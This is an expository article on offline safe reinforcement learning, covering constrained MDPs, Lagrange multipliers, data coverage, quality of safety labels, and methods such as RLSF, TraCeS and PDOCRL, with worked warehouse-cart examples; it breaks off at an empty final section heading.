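# Enforcing safety constraints in offline reinforcement learning when the labels are final

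## Constraints, costs and fixed datasets

Offline safe reinforcement learning means learning how to act from a fixed set of records while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. It combines safe reinforcement learning, which adds constraints to the usual goal of earning reward, with offline reinforcement learning, which uses existing data without further experiments. Hospitals, robot makers and developers of self-driving cars have reason to want both because they hold large records of past decisions and cannot let a partly trained program practise on patients or in traffic.

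### Reward, cost and budget

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, acts in steps. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number, the reward r, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy π, which gives every action a probability in every state. One run from start to finish is an episode. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the sum of rewards over an episode, averaged over everything random in the policy and the environment:

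J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 all steps count alike.

Take a warehouse cart that earns a point for every box it delivers. Its best policy may well be to drive flat out and clip a shelf now and then. The designer could subtract points for collisions, but would then have to say how many boxes a collision is worth, and few people have a number for that. It is often easier to say how many collisions are tolerable. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) starts from that kind of statement. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action; "constrained" means that each step carries, besides its reward, a separate cost c(s, a), which for the cart is 1 on a collision and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost J_c(π) has the same form as the return, with c in place of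 r, and the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b,

where b is the budget. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular of the seven formulations they compare, and find that most work on safe offline learning uses it.

The cost can measure something other than injury, such as energy use. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. The example also shows a weakness of the CMDP, because a car can meet this limit on average and still run out of charge on some trips.

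### What "safe" can mean

Suppose one cart collides exactly once in every episode, while another has no collisions in nine episodes out of ten and ten collisions in the remaining one. Both average one collision per episode, so both are feasible with b = 1, and the CMDP does not distinguish between them on safety.

A stricter definition of "safe" requires the cost of every step to stay under a threshold with probability 1. Both carts fail this requirement. Wachi and colleagues associate this definition with settings such as planetary exploration and medical treatment, and they note that it usually lowers the return because fewer policies qualify.

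A bound on the probability of violation falls between the two. It allows at most a fraction δ of episodes to contain an unsafe step. The erratic cart satisfies this bound at δ = 0.1, but the steady cart fails it at every δ below 1.

A budget on expected cost can guarantee a bound on the probability of a violation, but a policy can meet that bound and still exceed the budget. Wachi and colleagues show, by adding up the probabilities over the steps, that the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. So if the cost is 1 for each unsafe step and b = 0.05, at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step. The erratic cart has a violation in only 10% of its episodes, but a budget of 0.1 would rule it out because its expected number of violations is 1. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point for robots in *Towards Probabilistically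 Safe Reinforcement Learning*: with a suitable choice of cost, the expected-cost constraint can imply the probability constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

The substitution also requires γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 adds only about 0.13 to the discounted total. If every collision came that late, a discounted budget of 0.05 would allow a collision in about 37% of episodes.

Averaging over steps weakens the safety constraint further. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the requirement that a whole episode be safe with a requirement on the average probability of being safe at each step, and states that meeting the new requirement is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, if every 100-step episode contains exactly one unsafe step, the average is 99% even though no episode is safe.

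Theorems about learning often hold "with high probability", but this probability is different from the ones above and usually refers to randomness in the data or the training run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, with high probability over the learning process, its selected policies meet the expected-cost limit, though a single episode may still exceed it. A policy with a 99% guarantee of this type could therefore exceed the limit in a third of its episodes.

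### Turning the constraint into a price

The standard way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost and then adjust the price. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, and the constrained problem becomes

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − b).

For a fixed λ the term λb is a constant, so it has no influence on which policy wins. If reward and cost share the same discount factor, what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. This is why the method is so convenient: any algorithm that can maximise a reward can serve as its inner loop. The outer loop compares the cost of the resulting policy with the budget and moves the price accordingly:

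λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c(π) − b)),

with α a small step size. Cost above budget raises λ, and cost below budget lowers it.

An invented example with three policies for the cart shows the price at work. The last three columns give J(π) − λJ_c(π).

| Policy | Return | Cost | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 80 | 60 | −60 |
| Moderate | 80 | 10 | 75 | 70 | 40 |
| Slow | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

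With a budget of 10, the moderate policy is the right choice, and any λ between 2/3 and 3 selects it. A smaller λ selects the fast policy, and a larger one sacrifices 30 points of return for more safety than the budget requires.

If the budget is raised to 20, no single policy in the table has exactly that expected cost, but the fast and moderate policies tie at λ = 2/3, and the agent can choose between them with a weighted coin toss at the start of each episode. Driving fast in one episode out of three gives an expected cost of 20 and a return of about 87. This mixture is the best feasible choice available from the three policies. A third of its episodes still cost 40, twice the budget, which is allowed because b limits the expected cost rather than the cost of each episode.

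The outer loop requires the value of J_c(π) for the current policy. With a cart and an empty warehouse, we can get it by running the policy and counting the costs. Without new runs, the update has to rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates the current policy's cost from data that other policies produced.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish three settings in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In online learning, the agent gathers data with its current policy, learns from it and gathers more. Off-policy methods also reuse data from earlier policies, though they normally keep collecting. In offline learning, which older papers call batch learning, the agent trains on a static dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, and uses the new policy in the environment only after training ends. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture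 of policies, that produced the dataset. In hospital records, for example, it is the way the physicians treated their patients.

Training of this kind harms nobody, since nothing happens outside the computer. The risk moves to the day of deployment.

A policy can improve on the recorded behaviour only by acting differently. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened had the physician chosen the other drug. Estimates learned from one distribution of states and actions must then hold on another, a mismatch called distribution shift. Part of it arises because the new policy reaches states that the old one seldom visited. Optimisation adds to it, because a search for the highest estimated reward or the lowest estimated cost favours actions whose reward is overestimated or whose cost is underestimated. A cost critic, a learned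 function that predicts the future cost of an action in a given state, may be accurate for common actions but predict far too low a cost for a rare one, which leads the search to pick the rare action.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem to two actions in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. One has a true average reward of 1 and makes up nearly the whole dataset. The other has a true average reward of 0 and appears once. Each recorded reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A learner that picks the action with the higher recorded average chooses the worse action at least 7.5% of the time. Adding more records of the better action does not fix this, because the error comes from the single record of the worse one.

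Pessimism is the usual remedy. The learner subtracts a margin from each estimate, with a larger margin when there are fewer records, and then chooses by the reduced values. In Chen and colleagues' version, the margin for an action seen N times is √(2 log(4A/δ)/N), where A is the number of actions and δ is here the accepted chance of error. With two actions and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 3.2 for an action seen once and 0.1 for an action seen a thousand times. The worthless action would now need a recorded reward above 4 to win, which is four standard deviations above its mean. For costs, the learner adds the margin instead, so it treats a rarely tried action as having a high cost until the data show otherwise.

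Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions by supervised learning, stays even closer to the data. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that it largely prevents distribution shift but often cannot beat the behaviour policy. Over a long episode, one mistake can still put a cloned policy in a state that no record covers, where it goes on making mistakes. Levine and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a policy with an error rate of ε on recorded states makes a total number of mistakes that grows as H²ε, where H is the episode's length. A learner that may run its policy and ask for the right action in each new state reduces this to Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first bound allows a mistake at every step, while the second gives one expected mistake in the whole episode.

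Staying near the data also does not make a policy safe if the behavior in the data is unsafe. If a pessimistic learner is trained on logs of reckless drivers who rarely slow down, it will have good evidence about reckless driving but little about slowing down, so it will penalize slowing down as uncertain.

### Measuring coverage

How far a dataset can support a policy depends on its coverage. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of steps, discounted if γ < 1, on which policy π is in state s and takes action a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset that shows the same pair. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

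C = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

If a policy turns sharply at a junction on 20% of its steps, and the data contain that turn on 2% of theirs, the ratio for this pair is 10. C is then at least 10, and higher if another pair has a larger ratio. C cannot be below 1, because both sets of shares add up to one, and it equals 1 when the policy visits every pair in the same proportion as the data. If the policy relies on a pair that is missing from the data, C is infinite. Steier (2026) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that further improvement from the data is then impossible without extra assumptions.

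How much the dataset must cover depends on which policy goes into the numerator. Earlier theory required a bounded ratio for every possible policy, so the dataset had to cover everything a policy might do. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) requires a bounded ratio only for the optimal policy, so a dataset of pure expert behaviour qualifies, with C = 1. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) applies the same ratio to problems with a cost budget. Theorems of this kind require more data as C grows.

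In practice, C is hard to know because its numerator depends on which states the new policy would visit, and finding that out for certain would require trials the learner cannot run. Steier recommends estimating proxies for C and holding back deployment when they look poor.

C also depends only on the number of visits, not on the labels recorded for them. A dataset could include the sharp turn a thousand times with the wrong cost label every time, and C would be the same as if the labels were correct.

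### Trials, labels and corrections

A cost label is a recorded judgement of safety, attached to a step, a segment or a whole episode. The labeller is the person, monitor or formula that made the judgement. An offline learner may be unable to run new trials, get new labels or correct old ones, all of which an online learner can usually do.

A dataset can be fixed without its labels being final, and the reverse, though people tend to call both situations "offline". A hospital cannot try out a new dosing rule on patients, but a panel of clinicians can reread the charts and change a label from "safe" to "unsafe". A robotics group may have the opposite problem, with a simulator that can produce unlimited new episodes but no access to the person who used to judge them. Labels can also be final for only part of the data, as when a safety officer is still judging new footage but mistakes in old incident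 reports can no longer be corrected.

The standard definition of offline learning keeps the dataset fixed during training, including the rewards. It does so because interaction is expensive and dangerous, but rereading a chart to check a label involves little expense or danger. Whether anyone can revisit the labels depends on the application, and is worth establishing before choosing a method.

If the cost is a formula over recorded quantities, such as speed above a limit, anyone can recompute it for any recorded step, so losing the labeller does no harm. But if the labels came from a person's judgement or a sensor that is no longer available, their quality is fixed.

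Safety labels vary in quality. Exact labels give the true cost of every step. The benchmark in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) has exact labels because its episodes come from simulators that compute a cost at each step. Sparse labels are correct but few. For example, a single "unsafe" label on a 200-step episode does not identify which step made it unsafe.

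Noisy labels are wrong at random. If a monitor mislabels 10% of collision steps and 10% of collision-free steps, a true collision rate of 5% appears as 14%. Someone who knows the error rate can recover the 5%, and more data make the estimate more precise.

Systematically wrong labels are worse, because their errors all go in the same direction and more data does not correct them. Suppose the cart has no rear sensor and fails to record half its collisions. The fast policy in the table above has a true cost of 40, but its recorded cost is 20, so it passes a budget of 20 however many episodes are in the log. Liu and colleagues built a filter that deliberately produces such errors by relabelling some high-cost episodes as low-cost and raising their rewards. They call the result noise, but these errors do not average out, because they always make dangerous behaviour look both safe and rewarding.

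Labels can also be missing, either because nobody judged the behaviour or because the logging system had no column for the label. A missing label is different from a label of zero, but many file formats store them the same way. If a log contains no recorded collisions, the cart may have hit nothing or its bump sensor may have been unplugged, and a reader can't determine which from the log alone.

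## Safe learning when the labeller still answers

While the labeller is still available, someone can ask whether the bump sensor was unplugged, and a learner can submit its new behaviour for labelling as it appears. Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) relies on the labeller's answers throughout training, which makes it a useful contrast to the offline methods. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) starts from a task in which the designer knows the reward and the budget b but cannot write down the cost function. In driving, for example, an aggressive lane change is easier to recognise than to define.

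### One round of RLSF

Training repeats five steps:

1. The current policy runs for a fixed number of episodes.
2. The algorithm picks out the episodes with enough unfamiliar states.
3. The labeller watches each of these episodes, then goes through it in segments of k steps and marks a segment "unsafe" if any step in it was unsafe.
4. A neural network, the classifier, trains on the stored labels to estimate how likely each state-action pair is to be safe.
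5. The classifier assigns a cost of 0 or 1 to every step of the new episodes, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves a policy in small steps, using episodes the policy has just produced. PPO-Lagrangian adds the multiplier λ. Chirra and colleagues call their feedback "offline", but they only mean that the labeller works between rounds. Their method keeps running the policy and asking the labeller new questions.

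### From segment labels to step costs

A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the obvious estimate of the probability that it is safe is the product of the step probabilities p(s, a). This product shrinks toward zero as segments get longer, and for 500 steps that each have a 99% chance of being safe, it is below 1%. When Chirra and colleagues trained on it directly, the gradients vanished or exploded.

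They therefore use a surrogate loss, in which every step inherits the label of its segment:

L = −[ Σ over steps in safe segments of log p(s, a) + Σ over steps in unsafe segments of log(1 − p(s, a)) ]

This loss is never smaller than the original one, so a low value guarantees a low value of the original. Let d_g(s, a) be how often a pair appears in segments labelled safe, and d_b(s, a) how often it appears in segments labelled unsafe. The loss is smallest at

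p*(s, a) = d_g / (d_g + d_b),

and RLSF gives the pair a cost of 1 if p* is below one half.

Suppose the warehouse cart must pass a doorway to reach a crowded loading bay. The doorway appears in 30 labelled segments, and in 20 of them the cart then hits something in the bay. Passing the doorway is harmless, but it has p* = 10/30 and so gets a cost of 1. The collisions appear only in unsafe segments, so they have p* = 0 and also get a cost of 1.

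If the labeller makes no mistakes, the inferred cost can be too high but never too low. An unsafe pair makes every segment containing it unsafe, so its d_g is zero and its inferred cost is correct. A safe pair may get a cost of 1 because it appears in segments with unsafe pairs. The inferred cost of a policy therefore exceeds its true cost by the expected discounted number of visits to safe pairs with d_b > d_g. If a policy passes the doorway three times per episode and collides once, its true cost is 1 and its inferred cost is 4 (with γ = 1). A budget of 2 would rule this policy out even though it is feasible. However, any policy that meets the budget on inferred cost also meets it on true cost.

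Shorter segments reduce the overestimate, and one-step segments eliminate it. Chirra and colleagues also tried raising the budget to compensate, which improved results on one task. The guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

The proof assumes that every state-action pair has appeared in a labelled segment. For a pair that never has, p* is 0/0. The network still extrapolates a value from other pairs, and may give a dangerous action a cost of 0. If the policy takes that action 30 times in an episode, the episode's true cost can be 30 while its inferred cost is 0.

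### Asking about unfamiliar states

RLSF chooses its questions to fill these gaps. It treats a state as novel if it has never appeared in a labelled episode, and sends an episode to the labeller if it contains at least e novel states. (The paper's pseudocode mistakenly reverses this test.) Exact states seldom recur in continuous tasks, so a hash function maps similar states to the same binary code and the algorithm counts codes. The number of questions falls as fewer states are new, without a preset schedule. In a comparison with about 2,000 questions per method, novelty sampling did better than choosing episodes at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

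It meets the proof's assumption only approximately. An episode with fewer than e new states goes unlabelled. An untried action in a familiar state doesn't count as new, because counting state-action pairs made performance worse.

Later questions can still correct some of the remaining errors. If the inferred cost of an area is too low, the policy goes there, the labeller may see the result, and the estimate rises. If the inferred cost is too high, the policy stays away and collects no evidence against it. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this loop partly explains why their policies became too cautious when they kept only about two rounds of feedback. With a labeller present, the loop helps correct underestimated costs, which are the dangerous errors. Once the questions stop, those errors remain, and optimisation steers the policy towards the affected actions because their inferred cost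 is low.

### Results with a simulated labeller

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios. A script generated the labels from the true cost, so they contained no human error. The table compares RLSF, averaged over six runs, with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian given access to the true cost. The Circle and Swimmer tasks forbid certain positions, Walker2d has a speed limit, and the Goal tasks have obstacles. For the first four tasks, the budget is zero and the table shows the share of steps with a violation. For the two Goal tasks, it shows total cost against a budget of 40.

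| Task | One label covers | Episodes shown | Return: RLSF / known cost | Cost: RLSF / known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 steps | 890 | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% |
| Car Circle | 500 steps | 1,063 | 9.4 / 14.3 | 0.54% / 0.84% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 1,000 steps | 647 | 16.1 / 22.6 | 0.01% / 3.91% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 steps | 4,170 | 2,783 / 2,947 | 0.05% / 0.16% |
| Point Goal | 1 step | 7,892 | 24.7 / 26.2 | 35.1 / 34.2 |
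| Car Goal | 1 step | 3,867 | 24.3 / 27.4 | 41.3 / 41.7 |

On Point Circle, fewer than 900 yes-or-no labels were enough to keep violations to about ten steps in 500, which still exceeds a budget of zero. The theorem covers a policy that meets the budget under the ideal inferred cost, but neither the network nor the multiplier guarantees such a policy.

The Goal results depend on far more labelling than the episode counts suggest. Contact with an obstacle is so brief that Chirra and colleagues labelled every step. For Point Goal, this comes to almost eight million labels, which a script can supply but a person cannot.

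### TraCeS and other successors

RLSF needs to know the budget. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, drop that requirement. Their labels only record whether an episode was still acceptable at a given checkpoint, and a network estimates the probability that no violation has happened so far. This probability can only fall as the episode goes on, and the fall at each step becomes the cost of the step:

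cost at t = −log( P_t / P_{t−1} )

A step that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 has a cost of about 1.1. To make at least 90% of episodes acceptable, PPO-Lagrangian keeps the expected sum of these costs below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The bound is only as accurate as the network's probabilities. A harmless step such as passing the doorway should have a low cost if it is also common in accepted episodes.

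On eight tasks with a true budget of 25, TraCeS kept its average cost within the budget on all eight and RLSF on seven. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six tasks and used fewer labelled episodes on six. On Walker2d, however, RLSF earned 2,798 at a cost of 0.3, while TraCeS earned 2,211 at a cost of 24.1, though RLSF used almost three times as many labelled episodes. Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a human labeller judged whether a simulated robot fell within 150 steps. After 100 labelled episodes per run, the robot stayed up in 20 of 30 trials with TraCeS and 15 with RLSF.

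Before training the policies, Low and colleagues trained both cost models on an existing offline dataset. The TraCeS network was then 89% to 97% accurate on held-out labels. They do not treat this accuracy as the main indicator of safety, because new labels keep refining the network. If the labels were final, this first version would set the costs.

Several other methods keep the labeller involved. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) asks people to compare pairs of episodes for helpfulness and harmlessness during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the cost function and the budget. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bounds the number of yes-or-no answers a learner needs. The bound's leading term grows as 1/ε⁸,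 where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies that term by 256.

Other work has moved to fixed data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses preferences and binary safety labels collected in advance. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) learn from stop signals with no further queries in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. They point out that RLSF and TraCeS both depend on a labeller during training.

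### The multiplier with and without new episodes

Losing new episodes also changes how λ is updated. Online, one episode of the current policy is enough to update λ. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts λ after each episode in proportion to that episode's cost minus b. The cost of one episode is noisy, but its expected value is the true cost of the policy that ran. In RLSF the classifier supplies the costs, so they may be wrong, but the states and actions still come from the current policy.

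An offline learner has to predict the cost. The off-policy objective in *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, uses a cost critic Q_c for this. The corresponding update is

λ ← max(0, λ + α (E[ Q_c(s, π(s)) ] − b)),

where the average runs over states from the dataset. Only the action π(s) comes from the new policy. Gelo and colleagues compare b with the average cost of a batch of data instead. If that average uses recorded costs, it describes the behaviour policy and stays the same however the new policy changes.

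*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that choosing actions for their low estimated cost favours underestimates, even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 15, and each estimate is independently 5 too high or 5 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 10 three times out of four, and 12.5 on average. Errors in a reward critic are harmless as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost critic's estimates also have to fall on the correct side of the budget.

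The three cart policies from the previous section illustrate this, again with a budget of 10. The moderate policy (return 80, cost 10) meets the budget, but the fast one (return 100, cost 40) exceeds it. The multiplier λ starts at 0.5 and α is 0.05. Suppose the offline critic predicts a cost of 8 for the fast policy and the correct costs for the other two. Both learners start with the fast policy.

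| Update | Online: measured cost | Online: new λ | Offline: predicted cost | Offline: new λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.0 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.0 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.0 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.0 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.0 | 8 | 0 |

The online learner switches to the moderate policy after one update and stays there. The offline learner ends with no penalty on cost, and its cart has four times as many collisions as the budget allows, although its training log shows a predicted cost well below 10.

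Holding λ at 2 would not help, because with the critic's figures the fast policy still scores 84 and the moderate one 60. The same wrong cost estimate distorts both the choice of policy and the setting of λ. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) identifies this double role as the reason off-policy methods can fail to satisfy the constraint. Its method allows for uncertainty in the estimate but gives up some reward.

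Choosing a fixed λ in advance is no easier. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice would typically require new runs or online validation data. At one budget in its drone experiment, five fixed values of λ gave normalised costs ranging from 0 to 18, where 1 is the limit.

### Asking every question at the start

An experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) separates the effect of losing the labeller from the effect of losing new trials. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the reward. A labeller compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a network learned to predict reward from the comparisons, and the agent maximised the predicted reward. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and the labeller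 made the rest during training.

In one ablation, a test that removes a single component, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent visits different states as it trains, so the network had learned only part of the reward. They conclude that feedback has to continue during training.

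The timing of the questions is the remaining explanation for the failure. A program with access to the true reward made these comparisons, which rules out wrong labels, and the agent could play as much as it liked, which rules out a lack of trials. However, the experiment concerned reward rather than cost, and nothing kept the agent close to the labelled behaviour, as pessimism would in an offline method.

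In a more encouraging experiment with RLSF, Chirra and colleagues froze the cost classifiers they had trained with one robot and used them to train a different robot, Doggo, on the same tasks with no new labels. On the Goal task, using the frozen classifier instead of the true cost lowered Doggo's average cost from 40.9 to 37.3, against a budget of 40, but also lowered its return from 1.45 to 1.20. The classifiers had learned from labels requested throughout the first robot's training, and they used only features of the task, such as distances to obstacles. Final labels can evidently be enough if they already cover the situations the new policy will encounter.

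### Violations during online learning

In the cart example, the online learner found the right policy because it first drove fast and had 40 collisions in an episode. RLSF has the same drawback, because the labeller can mark a segment "unsafe" only after the unsafe behaviour has happened. In the driving scenarios, the untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, making the labels useless.

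Low and colleagues say that TraCeS is meant to become safe eventually and can violate the constraint while it learns. Their longer experiments ran for ten million steps, or 10,000 to 20,000 episodes. Violations during learning are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in a hospital.

Updating the multiplier λ can itself cause violations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows that the usual update makes cost oscillate around the budget and overshoot it. The update adds up past excesses, so λ is slow to rise when cost goes over the budget and slow to fall when cost drops back under it. The paper dampens the oscillations by also using the current excess and its rate of change to set λ.

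Starting from a policy that is already safe offers stronger protection. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) warns that without a known, strictly safe policy, a learner may be unable to guarantee zero violations during training. A hospital's current practice could serve as that policy, but only if its cost is below the budget by some margin.

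## What can be proved when the data cover only some behaviour

Without new trials or new labels, a learner has to judge every action from the log. The log may give no information about an action's safety cost, and an example with two actions shows the consequences.

### Two worlds, one log

Suppose the warehouse cart makes one choice per trip, between aisle A and aisle B. Its drivers have always taken A, so the log holds thousands of trips through A, with an average of one collision per trip, and no trips through B. The designer knows that B earns more reward and sets a budget of one collision per trip.

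In a safe world, B causes no collisions. In a dangerous world, it causes ten per trip. Nothing else differs, so both worlds produce the same log, and a learner that has only the log returns the same policy in both. If that policy takes B with probability p, its expected cost in the dangerous world is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p,

which exceeds the budget for every p above zero. A learner that guarantees the budget in both worlds can therefore never take B, even though B is the better aisle in the safe world. Another million trips through A would not help.

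With a budget of 1.5, the cart could take B on one trip in 18, but only if B is known never to cost more than ten. Without a known limit, p has to be zero again, because for any larger p some possible cost of B would break the budget.

With a budget of 0.5, even aisle A is too dangerous. A policy can meet the budget in the safe world by taking B at least half the time, but no policy can meet it in the dangerous world, where even the best one has a cost of 1. The learner's only sound output is therefore to refuse to return a policy and state that the data do not support the guarantee.

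Proofs of more useful guarantees usually assume that the data cover an optimal policy, meaning the best feasible one. This requires the policy's concentrability coefficient C, the largest ratio of its visit frequency to the data's, to be finite. With a budget of 1, the assumption holds in the dangerous world, where the best feasible policy always takes A and C = 1, but fails in the safe world, where the best policy takes B and C is infinite. Both worlds produce the same log, so no test on the log can establish whether the assumption is true.

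### Planning with visit frequencies

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, by Ko, Tewari and Hong, proves a guarantee under this assumption for an algorithm called PDOCRL. The paper states its constraints as rewards that must exceed a threshold. The formulas below use the equivalent form, in which a cost must stay within a budget.

PDOCRL starts from a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The unknowns are visit frequencies. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of steps that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The CMDP then becomes

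maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) subject to Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) b.

The factor 1 − γ turns a total into an average per step, so with γ = 0.99 a budget of 10 becomes 0.1 per step. The frequencies must also be possible in the environment. For every state s′,

Σ_a d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) P(start in s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a).

This flow condition requires the time spent in a place to match the arrivals there. Without it, the cart could spend every step unloading boxes and never fetch any. Once d is known, the policy can be found by division. For example, if the cart turns left at a junction on 6% of all steps and right on 2%, it turns left there 75% of the time.

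The learner cannot solve this programme directly because it does not know the transition probabilities P. But it can write d(s, a) = w(s, a) μ(s, a), where μ is the data distribution and w is the density ratio. A sum over d then becomes an average over the records, weighted by w. If the new policy makes a turn ten times as often as it appears in the data, every record of that turn has a weight of 10. An action missing from the data has μ = 0, so no finite weight can give it any visits, and the programme's solution cannot include a trip through aisle B.

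Turning the weights back into a policy is hard because it requires μ, which is usually unknown. Earlier methods such as COptiDICE instead imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high w. Ko and colleagues construct a one-step problem in which this approach picks the worse of two policies at least a quarter of the time, however large the dataset. The worse policy earns 1/14 on average and the better one 1/2. With the same weights and a known μ, the learner would have found an optimal policy. PDOCRL avoids the conversion by treating the policy π as a separate unknown.

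### Why PDOCRL does not evaluate each policy

The standard primal-dual loop improves the policy, estimates its cost and adjusts the multiplier λ. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this loop needs so much data. In each round, their algorithm PDCA sets λ to zero if the current policy's estimated cost is below the budget and to its maximum if the cost is above. The estimate must therefore fall on the correct side of the budget for every policy the loop produces, including ones it later abandons. If one of these takes aisle B, there is no data for estimating its cost. For this reason, their theorem requires the data to cover every candidate policy.

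PDOCRL works with a single quantity instead:

L = (1 − γ) Q(s₀, π) + average of w(s, a) [ r − λc + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a) ] + λ(1 − γ)b.

The average runs over the records, s₀ is the starting state, and Q predicts future reward minus λ times future cost. The bracket compares Q's prediction for a recorded step with the reward at that step plus the prediction for the next state. When Q is the true value function of π, the brackets average zero. The algorithm adjusts w and π to raise L, and Q and λ to lower it. It updates λ by comparing the budget with the weighted average of recorded costs, so it doesn't need a separate cost estimate for π.

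The proof that this is enough relies on a cap λ_max on the multiplier, and its core, leaving out sampling error, has three steps:

1. Give a covered optimal policy π* its true density ratio. Its L is then at least its true reward per step, whatever Q and λ are.
2. For any other policy π, Q could be the true value function of π. After minimising over Q and λ, L is therefore at most the true reward of π, and also at most that reward minus λ_max times the true excess of its cost over the budget.
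3. The policy that PDOCRL selects has an L at least as high as that of π*. So even after the deduction for excess cost, its true reward matches that of π*.

A policy over budget cannot pass this comparison if λ_max is high enough. The proof assumes that some policy stays below the budget by a margin φ per step (Slater's condition). Each extra unit of cost can therefore add at most 1/φ units of reward. PDOCRL sets λ_max = 1 + 1/φ, so the deduction for breaking the budget is always larger than the extra reward.

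### Saddle points that are not solutions

A saddle point is a combination of w, π, Q and λ at which no change of w or π raises L and no change of Q or λ lowers it. With unrestricted functions, saddle points correspond to optimal policies. In practice, Q must come from a limited class, such as the functions a particular neural network can represent, and a saddle point within that class may be spurious, meaning its policy is not optimal.

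Ko and colleagues give a five-state example that can be described using the cart. Turning left at the start leads to a corridor where the cart delivers one box per step from then on. Turning right leads to a second fork, where turning left lets the cart deliver two boxes per step and turning right leads to a dead end where it delivers none. With γ = 1/2, going left at the start and going right then left are both worth 1, while going right twice is worth 0.

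Suppose the class for Q contains only the values of optimal behaviour, and the only available density ratio is for the policy that goes left at the start. Q then assigns a value of 1 to turning right at the start, because optimal behaviour takes the correct turn at the second fork. The weights are zero at the second fork, so the recorded steps there do not penalise a wrong turn. The policy that goes right twice therefore gets the same L as the optimal policy and forms a saddle point, although it earns no reward.

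Every policy meets the constraint in this example, but if the dead end instead delivered two boxes per step with a collision on each, the same reasoning would produce a saddle point whose policy exceeds the budget.

The remedy is to enlarge the class for Q so that, for every candidate policy, it contains the true value functions for reward alone and for reward minus λ_max times cost. This condition is called all-policy realizability. In the example, Q can then take the dead-end policy's true value of 0, and its L drops to 0. Ko and colleagues call the condition strong and leave weaker ones to future work. It concerns the learner's functions rather than the data, so the data still need not cover every policy. But it is hard to check, since it depends on the true values of policies that nobody has run.

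### The guarantee

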